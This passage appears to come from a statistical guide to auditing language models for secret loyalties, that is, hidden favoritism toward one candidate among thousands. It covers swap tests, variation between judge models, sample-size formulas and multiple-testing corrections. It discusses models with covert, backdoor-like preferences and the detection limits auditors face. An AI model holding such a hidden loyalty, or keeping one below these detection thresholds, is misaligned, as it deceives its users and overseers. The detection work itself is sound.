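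All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance could be different for favoritism. It also varies between models. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) found in *CyclicJudge* that more capable models gave more consistent replies. On one benchmark of open-ended questions, they estimated zero variance between repeated replies for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model's replies barely vary, averaging several replies to the same question does little to reduce noise.

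### Messing's case for more judges

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) came to a different conclusion about repetition. The main example was the AILuminate safety benchmark. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four AI models as safe or unsafe, with several versions of the judges' instructions and repeated runs. Messing estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the average rating.

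The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% came from the wording of the instructions affecting judges differently. The overall effect of the wording and the effect of rerunning the same judge on the same response each accounted for less than 0.5%.

The usual standard error accounts only for variation between responses. In Messing's safety example and a second one on political ideology, it was 53–70% too small. If an auditor reported a standard error of 2 points, the true one could be 4.3 to 6.7 points. Collecting more data makes the reported interval more misleading. In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply, 95% intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000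 comparisons. This happened because the intervals had narrowed around that judge's opinion.

Some of this matters less in a swap test. If the same judge scores the replies about the candidate and the replies about the rival, its general strictness cancels out, but its bias for or against the candidate does not. Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself a score that tied for first place, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. A judge that favors the candidate could make an even-handed model look biased. Replacing the names with neutral labels before the judge reads the replies would help, as long as the rest of the text doesn't reveal who they are about.

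Judges don't always disagree this much. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judge models mostly agreed, and the variance from sampling new replies was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from judging. But agreement under one set of instructions may not carry over to another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tried two sets of judging instructions with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed on several of the questions. The auditor therefore has to choose and test a judge model together with its instructions.

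### Why the two give different advice

Wang recommends averaging repeated answers, while Messing found that repetition barely helped. Their conclusions differ partly because they repeated different things. In Messing's safety example, the 141 responses were fixed, and a judge rated each one repeatedly. Wang had the models under test answer repeatedly, and their answers vary much more than a judge's ratings of the same response.

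Messing did repeat the tested models' answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge. The goal there was to estimate each model's own accuracy, and differences in question difficulty accounted for about 80% of the variance. Wang compared pairs of models. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels most of the variance from question difficulty, so prediction noise makes up a larger share of what is left.

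They also worked under different constraints. HumanEval has 164 problems, so an experimenter who has used them all can only repeat them. Messing asked how best to allocate a fixed number of queries when more questions were available. Asking each MMLU question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of queries first on new questions and then on new wordings.

A swap test is a paired comparison, so Wang's finding that reply noise dominates may well apply to it. But an auditor can usually write more scenarios. A reply to a new scenario reduces reply noise as much as another reply to an old one, and it also reduces the noise from the choice of scenarios. Collecting more replies to the same scenarios is worthwhile once good new ones become hard to find.

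### How much wording matters

Messing's figure of under 0.5% is for the wording of the judges' instructions. The wording of the request to the tested model can matter far more. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and collecting 100 replies to each version from each model.

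| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the request | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated replies to the same request | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Models reacting differently to wording | 12.1% | 10.8% |

Wording greatly affected how original the ideas were but had very little effect on how many there were, even though both measures came from the same replies. An auditor therefore can't assume that the share found for one kind of score applies to another.

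The ten versions differed in more than phrasing. One told the model to act as a highly creative person, and another told it which kinds of ideas to avoid. The share due to wording depends on how different the wordings are. Messing dropped one MMLU prompt because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

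Changing a name in a swap test also changes the text, and that alone can change the model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they kept the gender and paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. In a second experiment, on medical triage, they tested 24 combinations of model, question and type of edit. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling could explain, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase that changed a similar amount of text.

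This is a serious objection to counting how often a name changes the answer. It applies less to the favoritism effect, which takes direction into account. If a model is merely sensitive to small edits, a new name will help the candidate in some scenarios and hurt it in others, and the average over many scenarios will be close to zero. Favoritism shifts the result in the same direction in most scenarios. Yang and colleagues detected such a bias when models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female made "professor" consistently less likely, though it changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

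An auditor who plans to collect ten replies to a scenario can, with little extra work, write it in ten ways and send each version once, instead of sending one version ten times. Averaging the replies then reduces wording noise as well as reply noise. The ten replies still share a scenario, so this doesn't replace writing new scenarios.

### Why temperature zero hides noise

Many model interfaces have a temperature setting that controls how random the replies are. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable next word, so its replies to the same request are nearly identical. An auditor might hope that this removes reply noise without any drawback.

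Sampling at temperature zero makes mild preferences look absolute. If a model picks a candidate with 60% probability in every scenario, then at temperature zero it picks that candidate every time, and the 10-point effect looks like 50 points. A model with almost no preference, picking the candidate with 51% probability, would give the same result. Havinga saw this in a model that had to guess whether a boy or a girl had written a phrase that contained no clue. The model gave "girl" an average probability of 59%, but "girl" was its more probable answer in 89% of cases.

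Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero can also increase the noise between scenarios. Suppose the probability of a certain answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios, which gives a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0, so the variance rises to 1/4. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes noise that the auditor could have averaged away with repeated replies, but triples the noise that only new scenarios can reduce. Wang found a similar trade-off in real models on a coding benchmark, where prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

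An auditor should therefore test a model at the temperature its users get. If an application uses temperature zero, or acts on the most probable answer, the exaggerated effect is the one that matters to the people affected.

A better way to remove reply noise is to read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, as Elbouanani and colleagues did with their labels. A sampled reply that picks the candidate scores 1 whether its probability was 55% or 95%, while reading the probabilities shows the difference without any sampling. This is partly why Havinga could detect such small gender gaps with 70 decisions. The method works only when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first, and many companies don't reveal the probabilities.

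### How many replies one comparison needs

If n independent replies are each scored 1 or 0, and the true share of 1s is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). The average of the n scores has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

The auditor flags the candidate if its share is more than z_α standard errors above 50%, with z_α chosen so that chance alone produces a share that high with probability α. For a one-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.645. The test is one-sided because the auditor is looking only for candidates the model treats too well.

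Now suppose the model does favor the candidate, by an amount δ. Its measured share will vary around 50% + δ. To flag it 80% of the time, the auditor needs 50% + δ to be at least 0.842 standard errors above the cutoff. This number is z_β, where β is the 20% chance of missing the candidate. The effect must therefore span both distances:

δ = (z_α + z_β) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² p(1 − p)/δ²

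In the running example, p is 0.5 for an unfavored candidate and δ is 0.10, so the auditor needs (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25/0.01, or about 155 replies. The standard error is then 4.0 points, and the auditor flags the candidate if it wins more than about 56.6% of the contests. The variance is slightly lower when the true share is 60%, but allowing for this reduces the number of replies needed by only two.

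| Favoritism effect | Share for the favored candidate | Independent replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52% | 3,865 |
| 5 points | 55% | 619 |
| 10 points | 60% | 155 |
| 20 points | 70% | 39 |

Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of replies needed. These numbers are for one candidate tested alone. Testing a list of 2,000 requires a stricter threshold and therefore more replies per candidate. The numbers also hold only if the favoritism shows up in ordinary scenarios, not just under some rare condition.

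If the model's replies about the candidate and the rival get separate scores, Miller's more general formula applies. In its one-sided form, the number of scenarios is

(z_α + z_β)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ²

where ω² is the variance of the true difference between scenarios, σ²_A and σ²_B are the reply variances for the two names, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of replies per scenario. Suppose a judge rates favorability from 0 to 10, ratings of replies to the same request have a standard deviation of 1, and the true gap between the names varies by 0.5 from scenario to scenario. Detecting an average gap of 0.3 with two replies per name takes 86 scenarios, or 344 replies.

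### Replies that share a scenario

The table assumes independent replies, but ten replies to one scenario all reflect whatever that scenario brings out in the model. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

ρ = σ²(scenario × candidate)/(σ²(scenario × candidate) + σ²(reply))

With the variances used earlier, 0.025 and 0.225, ρ is 0.1. Substituting ρ into the variance formula gives a variance 1 + (K − 1)ρ times that of SK independent replies. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With ten replies per scenario and ρ = 0.1, it is 1.9, so the running example needs 295 replies instead of 155.

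Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective number, SK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). As K grows, this approaches S/ρ but never exceeds it. With 60 scenarios and ρ = 0.1, ten replies per scenario are equivalent to 316 independent replies, a hundred are equivalent to 550, and the limit is 600. An effective number near 600 is enough to detect an effect of 10 points, but detecting an effect of 5 points with 80% power takes 619 independent replies, which these 60 scenarios cannot provide however many times each is repeated.

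Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each task and found values from about 0.30 to 0.77. These values are for raw success rates, which partly reflect how difficult each task is, so the correlation for a paired comparison should be lower. If a model always gives the same answer to the same request, ρ is 1 and a hundred replies to a scenario provide no more information than one.

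Ignoring the correlation makes results look more precise than they are. Miller measured this on three benchmarks with related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text, and found that the correct standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the naive ones. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the ratio averaged between 1.4 and 2.1. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 21% of unfavored candidates.

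The auditor can account for both terms of the variance formula by averaging the replies within each scenario and calculating the standard error from the S averages. The auditor can also resample whole scenarios at random many times and see how much the result varies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this kind of resampling.

### Using a pilot study

An auditor doesn't know ρ in advance but can estimate it with a pilot. One reasonable design would use 30 scenarios and 20 candidates, with ten replies for each combination. That is 6,000 replies, far fewer than in the full audit. The pilot uses several candidates because the estimate for any one of them would be rough.

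The variance among replies to the same scenario gives σ²(reply). The variance among scenario averages is larger than σ²(scenario × candidate) because each average still contains reply noise, so the auditor has to subtract σ²(reply)/K. In the example with ρ = 0.1, averages of ten replies would have a variance of 0.0475, and subtracting 0.0225 leaves the correct value of 0.025. Wang found that without this correction, estimates based on five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates of ρ stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks, but took at least 32 for complex reasoning.

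The auditor can then choose the cheapest S and K. If writing and checking a scenario costs c times as much as one reply, the best K is close to √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). For a single candidate with c = 10 and ρ = 0.1, that is between nine and ten replies per scenario. But an audit of 2,000 candidates can use each scenario for all of them, so the cost of writing it hardly matters. The best K is then as low as possible, and K = 2 is convenient because the auditor can try both orders of the names.

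With ρ = 0.1, these designs all have at least 80% power in the running example:

| Scenarios | Replies per scenario | Replies per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 | 155 |
| 86 | 2 | 172 |
| 60 | 4 | 240 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 |
| 20 | 31 | 620 |

With 15 scenarios, 80% power is out of reach however many replies the auditor collects.

Using many scenarios also protects against a poor pilot estimate of ρ. If ρ is actually 0.2, the design with 86 scenarios still has 77% power, but the design with 20 scenarios falls to 59%, even though it uses more than three times as many replies.

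The contract scenario needs no judge, since a program can read which bid the model chose. For open-ended replies, the auditor should have several judges score every reply in the pilot and calculate the favoritism effect separately for each judge. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points across judges, after allowing for chance, and the standard error from scenarios and replies is 4 points. Relying on one judge raises the total standard error to 5 points and lowers the power from 80% to 64%. Averaging three judges gives a standard error of 4.4 points and 74% power. If the judges differ by less than a point, one judge is enough.

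An auditor can use three judges without making more judge calls than with one. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges, so that each reply gets one score and every judge scores an equal share of the replies. Differences in the judges' average strictness then cancel out. When the researchers ranked five models with five judge calls per question, using a single judge put the wrong model first 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotation. In a swap test, the same judge should score both replies in a pair, so the auditor would rotate judges between scenarios. Rotation can't correct a bias that all the judges share, such as favoring a famous company, so the auditor should also have people score a sample of the replies without seeing the names.

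## False alarms across thousands of candidates

With 155 replies per candidate, the auditor in the running example catches the favored candidate 80% of the time and wrongly flags each unfavored one 5% of the time. Those rates are decent for testing a single candidate. But across the whole list, the auditor gets an average of about 100 false alarms (5% of the 1,999 unfavored candidates) and only 0.8 correct flags, so about 99% of the flags are wrong.

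A more powerful test would hardly change this. Even if the auditor never missed the favored candidate, only one flag in 101 would be correct. Correct flags are this rare because the base rate, the share of candidates the model favors, is only 1 in 2,000.

Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, proved a general version of this result. They were interested in experiments that send employers fictitious job applications, some with distinctively Black names and some with distinctively white ones, to find out which employers discriminate. Suppose a share π₀ of employers do not discriminate, and an auditor tests every employer at significance level α. Even if the test catches every discriminator, the share of accusations that are false is

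απ₀/(απ₀ + 1 − π₀)

and it is higher if the test misses some. As π₀ approaches 1, so does this share. With α = 0.05 and π₀ = 1,999/2,000, it is 99.0%.

False accusations can outnumber true ones even when guilt is not very rare. Kline and Walters fitted a statistical model to an experiment that sent four applications to each of 2,305 job listings, and estimated that 17% of the jobs discriminated against Black applicants. With two white and two Black applications per job, even a test at the 1% significance level would accuse more innocent employers than guilty ones.

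### The family-wise error rate

An auditor can reduce false alarms by using a stricter threshold, for example one that limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole list. With 1,999 independent tests at the 5% level, this probability is 1 − 0.95^1,999, which is practically 1.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5% for 2,000 candidates, the auditor flags only those with p-values of at most 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the model favors one candidate, each of the other 1,999 could produce a false alarm, and 1,999 × 0.000025 is just under 5%. The limit holds whether or not the tests are independent.

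Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and flags every candidate that Bonferroni flags, sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, where m is the number of tests. If it passes, the auditor compares the next one with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The limits can loosen because each correct flag leaves fewer candidates that could cause a false alarm. If an earlier flag was wrong, further errors don't raise the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm. With 2,000 candidates and one principal, the two methods are almost identical, since Holm's second limit is 0.05/1,999 and Bonferroni's is 0.05/2,000.

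Neither method helps if the p-values themselves are wrong, and errors that hardly matter at the 5% level matter a lot at 0.0025%. If the true standard error is 25% larger than the auditor thinks, an unfavored candidate passes the Bonferroni threshold about 23 times as often as it should, which raises the expected number of false alarms in the list from 0.05 to about one. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, the expected number is over 40. An auditor who ignores the correlation between replies to the same scenario could easily underestimate the standard error by that much.

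Auditors who calculate p-values by shuffling also need enough shuffles. With N random shuffles, the smallest p-value they can report is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 0.000025 takes at least 39,999 shuffles. Finke and Casper used a million, which would be more than enough.

The number of tests has to include everything the auditor looked at. If the auditor scores each reply for favorability, length and hedging, and reports whichever score gives the most striking result, the audit involves 6,000 tests rather than 2,000. For this reason, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) advises choosing the metrics before seeing the data.

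### What the correction costs

For a one-sided test at 0.000025, z_α rises from 1.645 to 4.056, and the sample-size formula gives (4.056 + 0.842)² × 0.25/0.01, or about 600 replies per candidate. The auditor then flags a candidate that wins more than about 58.3% of its contests. Testing the whole list takes 1.2 million replies, compared with 310,000 for the uncorrected test.

| Candidates on the list | Replies per candidate | Replies in total |
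|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 |
| 10 | 292 | 2,920 |
| 100 | 427 | 42,700 |
| 1,000 | 560 | 560,000 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 692 | 6.9 million |
| 100,000 | 822 | 82 million |

Making the list ten times as long adds only about 130 replies per candidate. The chance that a normally distributed score exceeds a cutoff z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so the z² needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and the number of replies per candidate grows roughly with z². The total number of replies grows slightly faster than the list, increasing by a factor of 2.14 when the list goes from 1,000 candidates to 2,000.

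A long list requires more replies mainly because each extra name needs its own, and only slightly because of the correction. The size of the effect matters much more than the correction. If the model picked the favored candidate 55% of the time instead of 60%, the auditor would need 2,400 replies per candidate and 4.8 million in all.

These figures assume independent replies. With two replies per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 660 replies per candidate, spread over 330 scenarios, and 1.32 million in total. Sixty scenarios would no longer be enough, however many replies the auditor collected from each, because at that correlation the effective number of replies would always stay below the required 600.

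### The false discovery rate

Controlling the family-wise error rate can mean missing many real effects. In one example from the University of Helsinki's *HDS2 FDR*, the Bonferroni correction finds only 27 of 100 real effects. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) argued that researchers often don't need such strict protection against false alarms. Someone screening thousands of chemicals for possible drugs can tolerate a few useless ones among those selected, as long as most are worth pursuing.

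If R is the number of candidates flagged and V is the number of false alarms among them, the false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero if there are no flags. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the whole audit. Because it is an average, the proportion in any particular list can be higher than the FDR. With an FDR of 5%, for example, most audits might produce no false alarms and a few might produce many.

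The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the limit (i/m) × q.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag the candidate at that rank and every candidate with a smaller p-value.

Suppose an auditor tests ten companies and sets both q and the family-wise error rate at 5%. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every company.

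| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | All three methods |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.0480 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | None |
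| 7 | 0.1900 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | None |
| 8 | 0.3600 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | None |
| 9 | 0.6200 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | None |
| 10 | 0.8700 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | None |

The auditor works up from the bottom of the table to rank 5, the first rank where the p-value is at or below its limit. The auditor then flags the top five companies, including the one at rank 4, even though its p-value is above its limit. An uncorrected 5% test would also have flagged the company at rank 6.

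If the auditor flags every candidate with a p-value of at most t, chance should produce no more than about m × t false alarms. When R candidates pass, the estimated share of false alarms is therefore at most mt/R. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure chooses the threshold that flags the most candidates while keeping this estimate at or below q. For the top five companies, the estimate is 10 × 0.024/5, or 4.8%. Adding the sixth would raise it to 8%.

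The difference can change a study's conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The original paper had reported lower mortality with one of them, based on a p-value of 0.0095. That p-value is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033, but it was the fourth smallest of the 15, which put it below its Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.013.

If the model favors nobody, every flag is a false alarm, so the false discovery proportion is 1 whenever the auditor flags anyone. The FDR then equals the family-wise error rate, so an auditor who applies the procedure at 5% has at most a 5% chance of flagging anyone.

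### Tests that share data

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but an auditor's tests are rarely independent, because the candidates are tested in the same scenarios and often against the same comparison entities.

In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the procedure also controls the false discovery rate (FDR) under a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a high score for one unfavored candidate must never make high scores for the others less likely. Comparing many treatments with one control group meets this condition under the usual assumption of normally distributed data. The same would apply to an auditor who scores every candidate against one shared set of replies about a control company. If those replies are unusually negative, all 2,000 candidates look better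 by comparison. The procedure still controls the FDR on average, but the false alarms will tend to cluster.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, faced a similar problem when they tried to identify which documents from a collection an AI company had used to train its model. They compared every document's score with the scores of the same set of documents known not to be in the training data, which made the p-values dependent. They proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the FDR if the collection's unused documents are statistically interchangeable with those in the comparison set. For this result to apply to an audit of favoritism, unfavored candidates would have to be interchangeable with the control entities, which is doubtful because their reputations differ.

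Positive dependence fails if candidates on the list compete directly with each other, since every win for one is a loss for the other. The auditor can avoid this by choosing rivals that aren't on the list, or can use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which works under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which for 2,000 tests is about 8.2.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is a poor choice when there is only one principal. It lowers the limit for the smallest p-value from 0.000025 to about 0.000003, which raises the requirement from 600 replies per candidate to about 720. Bonferroni needs only 600 and also works under any dependence among the tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli limits are looser than Bonferroni's only from the ninth-smallest p-value onward, so the correction is useful when the auditor expects to flag many candidates.

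### One principal, or 400 harmless preferences

How much an auditor gains from controlling the FDR depends on the number of real effects. The running example has only one, so if there are any false alarms, they make up at least half of the flags. The family-wise error rate is therefore at most twice the FDR, and keeping the FDR at 5% keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 10%. With 600 replies per candidate, Benjamini–Hochberg catches the favored candidate about 80.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Bonferroni.

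The two methods behave very differently if the model has many ordinary preferences. Suppose it also picks each of 400 innocent candidates 60% of the time, because they are famous or well liked, and the auditor has enough replies to detect nearly all of them. Benjamini–Hochberg would flag about 418 candidates, and its threshold would loosen to about 0.01, roughly 400 times the Bonferroni threshold. About 17 of the flags would be false alarms, which is within the proportion the procedure is designed to allow. But the principal would be one of 401 correctly flagged candidates, and the auditor couldn't tell from the result which one it was.

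A harmless preference still counts as a true discovery under the FDR. Each such discovery allows more parties to be flagged, so an auditor who wanted a short list of suspects gets a long list of the model's preferences.

Bonferroni's threshold doesn't loosen in this way, which helps if the harmless preferences are weaker than the loyalty. If the model picks the 400 innocent candidates 55% of the time, then with 600 replies each, Benjamini–Hochberg flags about 184 candidates and Bonferroni about 22. But if the harmless preferences are as strong as the loyalty, Bonferroni also flags about 320 of the 400. The auditor then has to change the null hypothesis, using a reference model or an empirical null, so that ordinary preferences no longer count as effects.

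An auditor looking for one principal should therefore control the family-wise error rate. Doing so loses almost no power compared with controlling the FDR when there is only one real effect, and it is safer if the null hypothesis is false for many innocent candidates. Controlling the FDR is better when the auditor wants to find as many of a model's preferences as possible.

### Public accusations and private checks

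The right threshold also depends on what happens to the flagged candidates. A false alarm wastes some queries if the auditor only runs more tests on them, but if the auditor publishes their names, it may damage a politician's career or a company's business and make people doubt the next audit.

Niu and colleagues chose to control the FDR because a list of suspicious documents might support legal or regulatory action. That seems reasonable for a publisher with thousands of documents, since a claim that an AI company used 500 of them is still mostly correct if 25 turn out to be mistakes. But if the claim is that a model secretly serves one particular senator, naming the wrong senator makes it false. Benjamini and Hochberg say that controlling the family-wise error rate matters when one wrong result would probably make the overall conclusion wrong.

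There is a case for publicity, however. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 large US employers on racial bias and planned to name them after peer review. They note that regulatory enforcement is slow and costly, and that many firms still break the rules after being fined. Employees, customers and the companies' own leaders might react faster if they knew which firms had done badly.

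The argument is weaker for secret loyalties, because the candidate that a model favors may not know about it, whereas the employers in that study made the hiring decisions themselves. Even a correct flag shows only whom the model favors, but readers will probably assume more if an auditor publishes the name. The auditor could instead tell the company that trained the model, which can look for the cause without a public accusation. An auditor who suspects the company's leaders would need to tell someone else.

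A lenient threshold would suit private checks, and a strict one would suit public statements. Neither 5% nor 0.0025% is obviously right for either use, because a p-value threshold doesn't reflect how harmful a false alarm or a missed bias would be.

### The probability that a candidate is favored

The auditor wants to know how likely it is that a given candidate is the principal. This posterior probability combines the evidence from the replies with a prior probability, the auditor's estimate before seeing the replies.

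Kline and Walters turned this into a decision rule. Let κ be the cost of investigating an innocent employer and γ the cost of leaving a guilty one alone. If p is the posterior probability of guilt, investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p)κ and not investigating has an expected cost of pγ. Investigating is better when

p > κ/(κ + γ)

If investigating an innocent employer is four times as bad as missing a guilty one, the threshold is an 80% posterior probability of guilt. If every accused employer is above that threshold, then on average fewer than 20% of them are innocent.

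In one résumé audit, employers discriminated at 17% of jobs, so that was the prior probability of discrimination at any one job. If an employer called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant, the posterior probability rose to 62%. If the white applicants also had weak résumés and the Black applicants strong ones, it rose to about 80%. Four applications per job were rarely enough to pass an 80% threshold. With ten, the auditor could detect about 7.5% of the jobs with discrimination while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others, largely because so few jobs passed the threshold at all.

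In the running example, each candidate has a prior probability of 1 in 2,000. Every contest that a candidate wins is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, times as likely if the model favors it, and every loss is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, times as likely. Multiplying these factors gives the likelihood ratio. For k wins in n contests it is

1.2^k × 0.8^(n − k)

Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds of 1 to 1,999 gives the posterior odds. A candidate that wins 88 of 155 contests just passes the uncorrected 5% test, but its likelihood ratio is about 3 and its posterior probability is 0.15%. A candidate that wins 350 of 600 just passes the Bonferroni test, with a likelihood ratio of about 3,060. Its own result gives it a posterior probability of about 60%, which isn't nearly enough for a public accusation.

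The auditor can set thresholds according to how bad each kind of error is. For a private check, missing the principal might be nine times as bad as a wasted investigation, which gives a probability threshold of 10%. A candidate then needs 344 wins out of 600. The favored candidate reaches this 92% of the time, and the expected number of false alarms is about 0.4. For a public accusation, accusing the wrong candidate might be 99 times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 99%. That takes 361 wins, which the favored candidate reaches only 48% of the time, but the expected number of false alarms falls below 0.001.

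### How Kline, Rose and Walters estimated the prior

In practice, an auditor doesn't know the prior but can estimate it from the data, as Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) did in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, for up to 125 jobs at each. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. The researchers then calculated a p-value for each company.

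Companies that don't discriminate should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those that do should mostly have small ones. The number of large p-values therefore gives an upper estimate of how many companies don't discriminate. If none of the 108 companies discriminated, about 49 should have had p-values above 0.55. Only 19 did, which suggests that at most 39% of the 108 don't discriminate.

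Benjamini–Hochberg in effect assumes that this share could be 100%. Replacing it with 39% gives a less cautious estimate of the false discovery rate. For each company, Kline and colleagues calculated a q-value, the estimated false discovery rate from flagging that company and all those with smaller p-values. They found 23 companies with q-values below 5%, and expected about one of them to be innocent. Applied to their published p-values, Bonferroni would flag two companies and ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would flag 15.

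The result for race didn't depend much on the estimated share of innocent companies. When the researchers used the upper end of its confidence interval, 60%, they still flagged 20 companies. For gender, they estimated that up to 83% of companies did not discriminate, and the confidence interval reached 100%. Another test clearly showed that the gender gap differed between companies, so some of them favored men or women, but the researchers could identify only one, which had a q-value below 5%.

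### When the data can't supply a prior

An audit for secret loyalties is in a worse position than the study of gender. Whether the model favors one candidate out of 2,000 or none, about 1,000 p-values should be above 0.5. Chance moves that count up or down by about 22, which changes the estimated number of favored candidates by about 45. The auditor therefore can't determine from the data whether to expect one principal or none.

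This matters a great deal for borderline results. The table shows the leading candidate's posterior probability under three priors. It assumes that the model has at most one principal, that every candidate is equally likely to be the principal, and that no other candidate won more than 340 of its 600 contests.

| Wins out of 600 | Certain that there is a principal | 10% chance that there is one | 1% chance that there is one |
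|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 97% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 360 | 99.9% | 91% | 47% |
| 370 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

With 350 wins, the same replies could support anything from near certainty to near dismissal. The posterior in the first column is higher than the 60% calculated earlier because the auditor now uses all candidates' results. If there is certainly a principal and no other candidate did well, the leader is probably the principal. If a second candidate also had 350 wins, each of the two would have a posterior of about 49%.

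The auditor also has to assume how strong the loyalty is. For a candidate with 360 wins, the likelihood ratio is about 177,000 if a loyal model would pick that candidate 60% of the time, but only about 8,300 if the rate would be 55%. Kline and colleagues could estimate the range of effect sizes from 108 companies, but an auditor with at most one principal can't.

Being cautious about the prior can lead to either more investigations or fewer. Kline and Walters considered an auditor who wants to limit the worst loss that any prior consistent with the data could produce. With losses that would justify an 80% threshold under their fitted model, this auditor would investigate jobs with posteriors as low as 18%. In the worst case, most employers discriminated, so missing them would produce a larger loss than accusing a few innocent ones. But in the study of 108 companies, Kline and colleagues assumed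 the largest plausible share of innocent companies, which leads to fewer investigations. Only the earlier calculation counts a missed discriminator as a loss.

A better response is to find which decisions are the same under every plausible prior. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (Petrou-Zeniou, 2026) develops a method for this and applies it to a program that helps low-income families move to Seattle neighborhoods where children tend to earn more as adults. Someone who knew the true distribution of neighborhood effects would choose the third of neighborhoods with the best expected outcomes. Without knowing that distribution, one could say with confidence that 9% of neighborhoods belonged in that third and 44% did not. The data were not enough to classify the other 47%.

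An auditor can do something similar by publishing the likelihood ratio and showing how the posterior changes with the prior. In the table, a candidate with 370 wins is a strong suspect under all three priors, while one with 350 needs more testing before anyone accuses it. Choosing whom to test further is easier, because if every candidate has the same prior and the same number of independent replies, the one with the most wins is the likeliest principal whatever that prior is. The order can change if the auditor has more replies for some candidates than others, since a high score based on few replies may be weaker evidence than a lower score based on many.

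## Groups, priorities and tests of the whole list

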